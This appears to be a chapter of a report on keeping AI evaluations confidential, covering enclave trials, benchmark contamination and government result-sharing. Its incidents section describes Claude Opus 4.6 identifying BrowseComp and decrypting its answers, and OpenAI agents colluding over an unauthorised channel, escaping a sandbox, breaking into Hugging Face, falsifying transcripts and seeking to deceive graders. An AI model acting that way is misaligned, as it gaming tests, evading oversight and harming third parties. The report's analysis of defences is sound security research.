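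There is no sign that Google looked at the prompts, and it had little reason to. The prompts were a selection from a large benchmark, used to test a cheap model already on sale, and Google's cloud business would have suffered if anyone had found out it had looked. But Isaac and colleagues go too far when they write that Google "cannot see" the prompts, because that was true only as long as Google's own system worked as described.

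The enclave still protected the prompts better than sending them through a developer's interface, where one careless logging setting can put them in a training set. In the enclave, they could have ended up there only if the uninspected code had leaked them. The trial therefore gave AVERI good protection against accidents and against a curious engineer without special access, but much less against a determined effort by Google.

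The difference would matter more for the future tests that Isaac and colleagues have in mind, such as tests of hacking ability and tests by government bodies. A state that wanted another state's questions could pressure the host, and a host that controlled the operating system, the verifier and the building could not easily claim that it was unable to help. If North and A repeated the trial with North's biology questions, they would want a neutral host and a verifier that the host did not run. A would also have to do the engineering that Google put off. The report on the *AViD Workshop 2026* adds that enclaves need enclosures that prevent or at least record physical tampering.

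### No scores and no timings

The partners published no scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A trial of confidentiality can succeed without published scores, but outsiders can't tell whether the evaluation found anything of interest. The partners could have used the scores to check for contamination, because AILuminate has both public practice prompts and unseen reserve prompts. If Gemini had done much better on the public prompts than on equally difficult reserve prompts, that would have been evidence of contamination. AVERI could have reported the difference without revealing any prompts.

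The partners also reported no measurement of the trial's computing overhead, and took their figure of less than 5% from NVIDIA's article. Even the higher overhead that Wang and colleagues found on this type of machine would be acceptable for a short test on one GPU.

Trask and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck, as the 2024 trial had suggested. They give no figure for the staff time, which would be the most useful number for an institute planning a similar test. They also repeat the wish for something like the browser's padlock, so after two years of work the process was evidently still too complicated for people who don't read attestation reports.

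The public evidence about the trial comes mostly from people who took part in it. *Double Blind Evals* lists 30 authors, 15 of whom give Google as an affiliation, including the first author, Andrew Trask, who also gives OpenMined. AVERI has some independence from Google because it took no payment for the work and refuses cash from leading AI companies. However, MINT Research notes that AVERI accepts credits for using those companies' models, including from Google DeepMind. The authors are open about the gaps, which counts in the report's favour.

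Larger models would need more than the single GPU used here. Trask and colleagues next plan to use many machines with encrypted connections between them, and to hide more of the model's architecture. According to the *AViD Workshop 2026* report, current enclaves are generally unsuitable for running the most powerful models at scale, because the weights take up several terabytes.

Agent tasks would be harder to run this way. Hidden code is safe only if it can't reach a network, but an agent usually needs one, so the evaluator would have to build the websites or target computers inside the enclave. Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could also contain a highly capable model during such a test, because if the model tampered with its weights or its sandbox, the hash would no longer match and the enclave would stop at once. This would require additional software that kept measuring the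 running system and that the model could not disable. The chip measures software only as it loads, so a model that broke out of its sandbox could change the code afterwards, as could an administrator with a remote login.

### Hospitals and the US government

Medical researchers faced a similar problem earlier, because hospitals can rarely release their patients' scans. MedPerf, another MLCommons project, sends the AI model to each hospital, which tests it on site. This keeps patient data in the hospital but gives every hospital a copy of the model. Trask and colleagues report that MedPerf has since evaluated encrypted medical imaging models in Google's Confidential Space, which can protect the model too. Their own claim to be first therefore applies only to testing one organisation's "frontier-class" proprietary model on another's closed benchmark.

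On 27 March 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, announced a research agreement with OpenMined. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says the partners will use PySyft and its successors to run evaluations in which the model, the data or the benchmark must stay confidential. It gives commercial secrets, data protection and national security as possible reasons for confidentiality.

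The planned research would inform voluntary standards and advice on measuring AI systems. NIST's examples are effects on the workforce and productivity, not biological weapons or cyberattacks. Studies of such effects would often use companies' internal records, and PySyft's mock data and approval steps are well suited to these. The studies would also let CAISI practise on material that does less harm if it leaks.

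From 1 January 2028, an Illinois law will require developers that build the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits and publish summaries of them, according to MINT Research. The audits check compliance and need not include a double-blind test. Carly Tryens of AVERI argues that such rules require security and privacy but give little guidance on how to achieve them.

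## Incidents: leaked benchmarks and models that went looking for answers

OpenMined and its partners designed the double-blind trials to stop a developer from reading an evaluator's questions. Questions often leak more simply, when benchmark makers publish them, other people copy them into papers and websites, and the software that gathers training data collects the copies. In 2026, models also found answers themselves while taking a test, and in one case they broke into another company's systems while trying to cheat.

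### Benchmarks in the training data

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, looked for signs of contamination in 31 open models that are now several generations old. They used GSM8K and MATH, two sets of mathematics problems that are each divided into a training set, which developers may train models on, and a test set for measuring the result.

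A model predicts text it has seen before better than new text. One measure of this is perplexity, which is low when a text doesn't surprise the model. For a text of *t* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*t*) × Σ log *p*(xᵢ | earlier tokens))

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Xu and colleagues also gave each model the start of a problem and checked whether it could reproduce the next few tokens exactly.

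A model might do well on either measure just because it is good at mathematics, so the researchers had ChatGPT write three reworded versions of each benchmark. In their example, a model correctly predicts 38.5% of five-token sequences in the original training problems and 21.5% in the reworded ones, a relative drop of 44%. If the drop is much larger for the training set than for the test set, the model was probably trained on the benchmark's training set.

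About half of the models showed signs of having been trained on benchmark training data. Trask and colleagues' figure for leaked benchmarks appears to come from this result, but it is weaker evidence of leaks than it sounds, because developers may use training sets as long as they disclose it. There was less evidence of leaked test questions. Alibaba's Qwen-1.8B reproduced all the sampled sequences in 223 GSM8K training problems and 67 MATH training problems, but in only 25 MATH test problems. The comparison can also miss leaks, because a model trained on both the training and test problems can look like one trained on neither.

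In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) deliberately leaked test questions into training data to measure how much this raises scores. They trained dozens of small models, with 34 to 344 million parameters, on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set and its solutions. Scores changed little with up to ten copies but jumped close to the maximum at about 100. Scores fell back to almost zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, because the models had memorised the solutions without learning mathematics they could use on other problems.

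One hundred copies made up about 2% of the largest model's training text. Leading developers train on far more text, so the same number of copies would be a tiny share of it, but larger models in the experiment benefited more from a given number of copies. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold may differ for leading models.

*Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (2025) found that models still got some leaked questions wrong. It flagged 35% of MMLU as leaked for a DeepSeek model. Removing the flagged questions raised some models' scores.

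Outsiders have little chance of detecting a small leak. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites a detector that examines a model's internal activity. The detector scored 54.0 and 51.9 on text that the model had seen once or twice, when guessing would score 50.

Keeping the questions private does not solve the whole problem. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five kinds of contamination, which could affect North's biology questions as follows:

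- **Direct:** the questions themselves are in the training data.
- **Derivative:** the training data includes the research papers from which North took the answers.
- **Temporal:** North asks the model to predict an experiment's result, but the result came out before the model's training ended.
- **Distributional:** the model has seen so many similar questions that it recognises the pattern and doesn't have to reason.
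- **Acquired:** the model finds the answers during the test.

Secrecy prevents only direct contamination. It can make acquired contamination less likely, but only if the model can't reach North's stored answers.

### Marker strings

A marker string, or canary, is a unique sequence of characters that benchmark makers put in their files. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. If a model can reproduce the string, it has probably trained on one of those files.

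Both uses depend on the developer's cooperation. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that the string has no effect if developers don't know about it, ignore it or want the test data in order to raise their scores. A dishonest developer could delete the string and keep the questions. Someone may also quote a question in a blog post without the string. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, has a marker string, but according to *Excess Separability* the practice has not spread, and the widely used benchmarks ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU have none.

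A string can also help show that private questions have leaked. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, puts the same string in its public files and in every unpublished question. If a model reproduces the string although its developers never had access to the public files, the private questions have probably leaked. Proving that a developer never had access to public files would be hard, so a separate string for the private questions would provide clearer evidence of a leak.

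*BetterBench* (2024), a guide to making benchmarks, suggests encrypting the test files and publishing the key as an alternative to a marker string. Web crawlers then collect only scrambled text, while anyone who wants to run the test can decrypt the files. The guide acknowledges that this works only against crawlers that aren't trying to get the data.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and BrowseComp

OpenAI's BrowseComp has 1,266 questions whose answers are on the web but hard to find. The answers were encrypted with XOR, a simple operation that combines each bit of the text with a bit of the key. Applying the same key again restores the text. For example, combining 1011 with the key 0110 gives 1101, and combining 1101 with 0110 gives 1011. The key was in the benchmark's public code.

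In March 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had answered 11 questions in the BrowseComp benchmark using material from the benchmark itself. In two of these cases, the model identified the test and decrypted the answer key. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* describes one case in which the model, after processing about 30 million tokens and running hundreds of unsuccessful searches, inferred that such an oddly specific question might come from a test. It ruled out another benchmark, GAIA, then identified BrowseComp and found the decryption key and the encryption method in the public code.

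The model wrote its own decryption program, but its web tool couldn't read the format of the encrypted file. It found another copy on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets, and decrypted all 1,266 answers. In one of the two cases, it checked the answer with an ordinary web search before submitting it.

The key was public, so the model didn't have to break the cipher, and a stronger cipher would have made no difference. The encryption protected the answers only if readers didn't look for the key, which was a reasonable assumption for web crawlers but not for a model built to find obscure information.

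The model tried the same strategy on 16 other questions and failed, in some cases because a site required a login. In four cases, it spent so much effort looking for the benchmark that it never gave a usable answer. Anthropic did not consider the behaviour a safety failure, because it had not told the model to limit its search.

The effect on the scores was small. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company blocked the leaked material and reran the 11 questions, and the model answered eight correctly. This lowered its multi-agent score from 86.81% to 86.57%. In the single-agent setup, Anthropic found three such answers and marked them wrong without rerunning the questions, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. An improved detection system had found answers that the original one missed, so both may have missed others.

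### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. Each task requires an agent to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden code called a flag. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards and ran the agents in a sandbox without direct internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the tasks. These made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed with each other during the incident, through a channel OpenAI had not authorised.

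Agents escaped from the sandbox and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the unauthorised message channel, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about an ExploitGym run, but staff on call advise that it need not stop |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes cyber evaluations after an outage that agents had caused |
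| 8 July | Agents regain internet access |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring detects unusual activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects that activity with the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its models' role |

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before anyone knew where it came from. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed it to autonomous AI agents running on an unknown model. OpenAI first said that its own security team had discovered the activity, but according to its later timeline, the decisive alert came three days after Hugging Face's announcement. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs.

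Hugging Face reported that the agents accessed five customer datasets and that it found no other customer datasets or models affected. An early version of its technical report, quoted in Axios' *Scoop*, described the five datasets as solutions to challenges from ExploitGym and CyberGym, a related benchmark. The later wording, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), says only that the datasets' names and files suggest a connection to the two benchmarks.

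According to OpenAI's technical report, agents downloaded two private CyberGym files, of 16 and 731 megabytes, and read ten protected rows of a dataset for evaluating models. They also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset on Hugging Face. A model that steals test material can therefore expose it to other people and to later training runs, even if the model gains nothing from the theft.

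It is unclear whether the agents obtained any useful solutions. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that the agents had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. Angulo and colleagues regard this as disputed, because an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research found a different main motive. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents most often joined the attack to learn how the scoring system worked so they could deceive it, although some wanted solutions to particular tasks.

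Most of the agents had already worked out the correct flags from ExploitGym's public code. They had read that the benchmark also checks how a model obtained its flag, and they treated failing that check as a risk. OpenAI's version of the grader had no such check, so the intrusion did not improve their scores.

### The tested model and the host as risks

In both cases, the model under test behaved like an adversary. A hard task and a way to reach the answers were enough to cause this, whether or not the model wished to harm the benchmark's owner. The UK AI Security Institute has found similar behavior beyond these two developers. According to *Scoop*, every model in the institute's cyber evaluations tried to cheat at least some of the time. Most cheating is far less serious than a break-in, however, and Angulo and colleagues caution that one incident with relaxed safeguards cannot be used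 to estimate how often such break-ins will happen.

Most confidentiality measures are designed to stop adversaries other than the model being tested. An enclave can't keep the model out, because the model runs inside it. Multiparty computation doesn't help if the model can use ordinary tools to fetch the answers from elsewhere.

Copies of a model can also collude. OpenAI intended most of the agents to work separately, but they shared discoveries and divided up the work. A developer that assesses risk one agent at a time will underestimate what hundreds can do together.

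The host was also a weak point. The agents went to Hugging Face because they inferred that it might store ExploitGym's solutions. They also took over a copy of CyberGym that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left exposed to the internet. According to Hugging Face, ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in running OpenAI's test. If North kept its questions in a private account on a site like Hugging Face, it would likewise rely on that site to resist every model that any developer was testing.

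### Which measures would have helped

OpenAI has tested some of its safeguards against what happened in July. Nobody appears to have replayed either incident with better-protected test data, so the effects of key custody, storage and isolation have to be inferred.

For BrowseComp, the simplest remedy would have been to keep the key private and grade the answers on a machine the model couldn't reach. But then people could no longer have run the whole test themselves, and would have had to send their models' answers to whoever held the key. Requiring a login for every copy would probably have helped too, since logins stopped some of the other attempts. Hashing the answers would have stopped the model from reading them directly, although it could still have checked its guesses.

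The damage in July would also have been smaller if the owners had encrypted their private benchmark files before uploading them and kept the keys off Hugging Face's servers. The break-in would still have happened, but the agents couldn't have read the files they downloaded. Storing the keys on those servers would have protected the files much less, because the agents collected many of the credentials they found there.

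Agents also tried to swap a program they were supposed to attack for one they controlled, though OpenAI found no evidence that any test ran the replacement. Checking each program's hash against a list stored out of the agents' reach should catch such a swap.

Stricter isolation might have prevented the July incident. The sandbox had access to a shared service for installing software, and the agents used that service to reach the internet. OpenAI could have installed the necessary software in advance and removed the connection, at least for tasks where it could predict what software was needed. It has since introduced more isolated sandboxes. This remedy doesn't work for BrowseComp because the test requires the web, so Anthropic has to block pages that contain leaked answers, and it can block only the pages it knows about.

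OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This may overstate how well the system would have worked, because the company had already studied the incident and had improved its monitoring for the retrospective review. An alert is also useful only if people act on it, and on 27 June they let the evaluation continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity after the most serious alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

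OpenAI also found that agents' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold with the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT. But Angulo and colleagues don't count instructions as proof that a test was sound, because instructions work only if the tested model follows them. Some safeguards would also defeat the purpose of a test meant to measure what a model can do without them.

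Evaluators also need evidence of what happened in each run. Angulo and colleagues argue that a benchmark's makers can't certify that every future model will take the test honestly, so whoever reports a score should state which controls were in place and whether anyone reviewed the transcripts. Because agents had falsified parts of their transcripts in July, the paper also recommends monitoring the boundary of the test environment separately. If North tested A's model as an agent, North could keep the network logs on its own equipment and withhold the score until someone had checked them.

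## How governments and developers share dangerous-capability results

Once someone has checked a score for signs of cheating, its owner has to decide who else may see it. Institutes and developers mostly settle this with agreements, security clearances and careful editing.

### Testing agreements in the US and UK

In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that give it access to their major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its UK counterpart. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reports that the UK institute had already tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and shared the results with the US institute.

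Agencies within a government can also share results with each other. In November 2024, the US institute set up a taskforce on national-security testing with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, according to Covington & Burling. A developer that shows a model to a standards agency may therefore also be showing it to the military.

OpenAI and Anthropic have given the UK AI Security Institute non-public tools and details of their safeguards, according to the institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. In *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), NIST announced that CAISI and the UK institute had helped to find security problems in both companies' systems, and referred readers to the companies' own posts for the improvements. Leaving the details to the companies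 lets them fix a flaw before describing it, but also lets them characterize how serious it was.

The UK institute calls this work voluntary. The American agreements were memoranda of understanding, which are normally not enforceable in court. A company that disliked an institute's findings could stop supplying models.

The two institutes now differ most in what they publish. The UK institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of testing. The government's summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, gives trends rather than company scores. For example, the time red-teamers needed to find a general way past a model's safeguards rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. The American institute, since renamed twice, has stopped publishing its research, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Former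 officials told AP that the White House had recently asked the institute's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the institute could alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it money and influence. While the institute publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it has toned down a finding.

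### Exchanges between countries and between companies

An international network of AI institutes has run joint tests since November 2024. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1, whose weights Meta had already released, on subjects such as general knowledge and performance in different languages. A later exercise added AI agents and hacking tasks, but took the tasks from public benchmarks. The members published joint reports on their methods and results, and have learned a good deal about why the same test gives different scores in different countries. These exercises did not require anyone to hand over a secret test, and they offer North and South little guidance on how to combine results that one government has classified.

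Developers have their own arrangement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities in advanced AI. This is the obvious channel for developer B's warning about its jailbreak, though B would have to decide whether to send it. The exchanges are private, so outsiders can't judge how often members share information or whether the warnings arrive in time.

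Rival developers have also published unflattering results about each other. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that in summer 2025, OpenAI tested two of Anthropic's models and Anthropic tested four of OpenAI's. Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more vulnerable to simulated misuse. Each company knew the other was about to publish too, which probably helped keep the reports fair.

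### What the EU can demand

The EU relies less on voluntary cooperation. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model itself, and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 78 requires everyone who applies the law to protect what they learn, including trade secrets, source code and classified information. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data, and must store it securely and delete it when they no longer need it.

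Article 78 leaves authorities free to exchange information with each other and issue warnings. It also lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have a suitable confidentiality arrangement with those regulators.

A voluntary code of practice adds detail to the rules for the most capable models. A company that has signed its safety chapter must submit a report on a model's risks and test results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time it puts the model on the market. The AI Office gets the report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. The public gets at most a summary, from which the company may remove commercial secrets and anything that would weaken its safeguards.

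The exception for national security could keep dangerous-capability results from the European Commission. If the US government classified a finding about A's model, A could not lawfully send it to the Commission, which would have to discover the problem through its own tests.

### The American testing framework

In June 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced models before release. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers. Developers can then give the government access to these models, subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and nondisclosure. The access lasts up to 30 days, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and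 the order classifies the benchmarking of cyber capabilities.

The White House finished the framework by 1 August but showed it only to participating companies. Sources told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define "state of the art". Outsiders could not tell whether allied governments would qualify as "trusted partners" with early access to the models, so an institute in South's position might not know whether it was allowed to ask.

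The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argued that the value of the records was "measured in weeks", because new models were already going through the secret review. The government soon produced 132 pages, but they revealed very little (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On 30 October, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found on the framework, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

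Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index of withheld records that came with the refusal. The framework is seven pages long. Another 28 records are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a model before release. The government says it drew up the partner lists from the companies' confidential customer lists, so it is withholding the names partly to protect business secrets. Without the names, the public cannot check whether the hospitals or power companies most at risk from a new model get early access to prepare for it.

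One of the government's grounds for withholding the framework is hard to reconcile with earlier accounts. In August, The Next Web reported that officials had classified the benchmarks and thresholds but not the framework. In October, the government withheld the framework under an exemption that applies only to properly classified information, though officials may have classified it in the meantime. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of the government's grounds.

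| Arrangement | What the parties share | Who receives it | Who can compel or block disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and UK testing agreements | Unreleased models, safeguard details and test findings | The institutes and the developer, and sometimes the public | The developer can refuse access, and the government can withhold findings |
| International network | Methods and scores, mostly from public material | Member institutes, then the public | Each member decides |
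| Frontier Model Forum | Vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities | Member companies | Each company decides |
| EU AI Act and code | Full reports on models and their risks | The AI Office, with a summary for the public | The Commission can compel, and national security law can block |
| US framework | Access to covered models before release | The government and approved partners | Formally voluntary for developers, while the government controls what the public sees |

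### A hacking test described in detail

On 1 December 2026, the UK institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) shows how much the institute disclosed about the test. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, a dedicated administrator workstation, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that looks for intruders. The models started on a machine with network access but no login credentials, and had to obtain a password hash for the research section's administrator.

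The institute also published exact results. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The median cost of a successful run was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

It also disclosed facts that weaken its headline result. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The institute had switched off a Windows security feature because it did not work well in the simulation, and nobody was defending the network. OpenAI's safeguards were also off. Without these details, readers could not have known that the models had an easier start than the institute intended.

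Press accounts of the report outline the models' methods but include no working attack code or transcripts. They describe work on network protocols, operating systems and cryptography, and models that built or repaired their own tools. This level of detail seems sensible because it lets a company judge how closely its own network resembles Zero Energy without showing criminals how to carry out such an attack, although they do learn that one is possible and cheap.

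The institute also wrote that the models' capabilities "likely exceed what we have shared". Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* takes this to mean that the test measured the minimum the models can do. That interpretation is more plausible than the idea that the institute was hinting at secret results.

At the same time, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours rather than days and to take offline any old systems they could not protect, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. OpenAI still had some control over what the public could learn, because the institute needed versions of the models without the usual safeguards, which only OpenAI could supply.

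### Cryptographic weaknesses described in outline

In July 2026, Anthropic published attacks on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and on a shortened version of AES, neither of which affected systems in use. It was more cautious with its next findings, which concerned lattices, the mathematical structures behind the main post-quantum standards. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) reports that the company showed these findings privately to several cryptographers in November before publishing them on 30 November. Anthropic had found no practical threat to today's systems.

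The title of the main paper leaked first. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026), reports that Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who claimed to have been briefed on the paper, posted a plain hash of its title on 29 November. By 7:10 the next morning, someone had recovered the title from the hash. Adding a long random value to the title before hashing it would have prevented this.

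The joint statement of 5 December covers different weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI are keeping the methods and exact dates of discovery secret, and say they consulted the government on what to disclose and when. They now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

Officials had known for some time that such findings were possible. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) traces the private discussions back to the summer and reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the US testing centre they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. The administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a request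 to confine the research to small teams that coordinate with the NSA. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) notes that the companies appeared to confirm on 5 December that they were continuing.

On 2 December, the NSA publicly urged faster upgrades, citing private disclosures from AI companies. The next day, Google and Mozilla announced plans to move away from P-256, a widely used form of elliptic-curve cryptography. Someone trying to find the secret weakness might start there, although both companies had reasons to replace P-256 anyway. This is another example of output leakage, because people can't protect themselves without revealing what they are worried about.

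### The argument over secrecy

The case for secrecy is strongest when the finding itself could be used in an attack. According to VandeHei, US intelligence officials feared that China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. Replacing cryptography takes years, so attackers could use a published method long before everyone had upgraded.

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, accepts part of this argument. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she supports careful disclosure when defenders need time, but opposes slowing the research. She argues that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells homomorphic encryption, so she has a commercial interest in people trusting cryptography, though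 her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

Critics of secrecy worry about claims that nobody can check. Ollie Whitehouse of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has called the undisclosed discovery new and valid. His confirmation is valuable, but it comes from another government agency, and independent cryptographers can't test it.

Some claims about secret attacks are easy to check. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), points out that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can confirm that it recovers keys and signs messages. If such an attack were secret, a sceptic could supply a new public key and a message, and the company could return a forged signature without revealing its method. But Green adds that subtler speed-ups are much harder to verify. A computer-checked proof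 can help, though experts still have to judge whether it proves the right statement, and publishing it would reveal the method. If exploiting the December weaknesses takes too much computation to be practical today, the companies may be unable to demonstrate the attacks at full scale.

The other main objection is that warnings come too late. The companies won't reveal when they made their discoveries, so outsiders can't work out how long everyone else went without a warning. A public commitment with an independent timestamp would have let the companies prove the date later. Gottheimer's complaint about the non-disclosure clause in Project Glasswing was also about delay.

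Secrecy can cause harm even when a finding is harmless. The mathematician Elliot Glazer called it "shameful" that Anthropic and others had kept the lattice paper secret for weeks, because he thought this had caused unnecessary panic. Mowshowitz replied that people would have complained either way, and that those who took the harmless paper as proof that nothing was going on were wrong. In *The world is not ending* (2026), Caputo, Pantazi and Kay describe a week in which apparently conflicting warnings confused even security experts and cryptocurrency prices plunged. Mowshowitz has the better argument about waiting, since Anthropic needed outside cryptographers to tell it how serious the result was. Glazer is right that the wait did harm, and a short public notice of what the paper did not threaten might have reduced it.

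The cryptographers who reviewed the lattice papers want AI companies to share which attacks they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent. Failed attacks are good evidence that a system is secure and give an attacker little help, so companies have less reason to keep them secret than successful ones.

The dispute over the American framework is about whether to publish its rules, not details of attacks. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. Congresswoman Lori Trahan also criticised the decision not to publish the framework. Chilson's distinction holds up well because leaking a test question can raise a model's score, unlike leaking a nondisclosure clause. Some parts of the procedure still deserve protection. A developer that knew the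 exact threshold could adjust a model to score just below it, and spies could use a list of trusted partners to choose targets.

### Which adversaries each measure assumes

Redaction, access tiers, classification and contracts mostly control people, while the technical measures control machines and keys. They fail in different places:

| Measure | Who it mainly stops | Who can still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
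| Redaction | Readers of the published version | Someone who fills the gaps from other sources, or a thief who gets the original |
| Tiered access | People without a good reason to see the material | An approved user who makes a copy |
| Classification | People without clearance, under threat of prosecution | A cleared insider, a foreign spy or the government that holds the material |
| Contract | A partner that fears a lawsuit or a damaged reputation | A partner that expects to get away with it, a thief, or a state that orders disclosure |
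| Encryption with separate keys | A thief or a storage company | Anyone who has or can obtain a key |
| Secret sharing and MPC | Custodians or partners below the agreed threshold | Enough parties acting together, or anyone who can work back from the result |
| Enclave | A curious partner or a remote administrator | A host with physical access, or a flaw in the chip |

Classification is the only measure here backed by the threat of prison, but it can also stop an institute from warning people affected by a finding. It doesn't protect a developer from the government itself. If North classifies a report on A's model, A can't prevent North's intelligence agencies from reading it and using the model's strengths.

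A and C need to read B's jailbreak to test their own models, so B has to rely on a contract with them. B could at least send the text only to named people and leave out the explanation of why the jailbreak works. Personal-data law may also apply to transcripts that identify red-teamers.

Technical measures help more when the parties need only a result. North and South could use MPC to count how many models crossed their threshold without exchanging the classified transcripts, though both governments would still have to approve releasing the total.

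None of these institutes, companies or regulators is publicly known to use secret sharing or MPC for dangerous-capability results, though a classified programme might. The closest public step is the US centre's research agreement with OpenMined, whose software ran the double-blind trials, but that agreement covers how to run confidential evaluations rather than how governments pool their findings. Institutes have practical reasons not to use these methods. An institute that trusts its partner can simply send a report, and one that doesn't would still have to trust the partner to enter honest results into the protocol.
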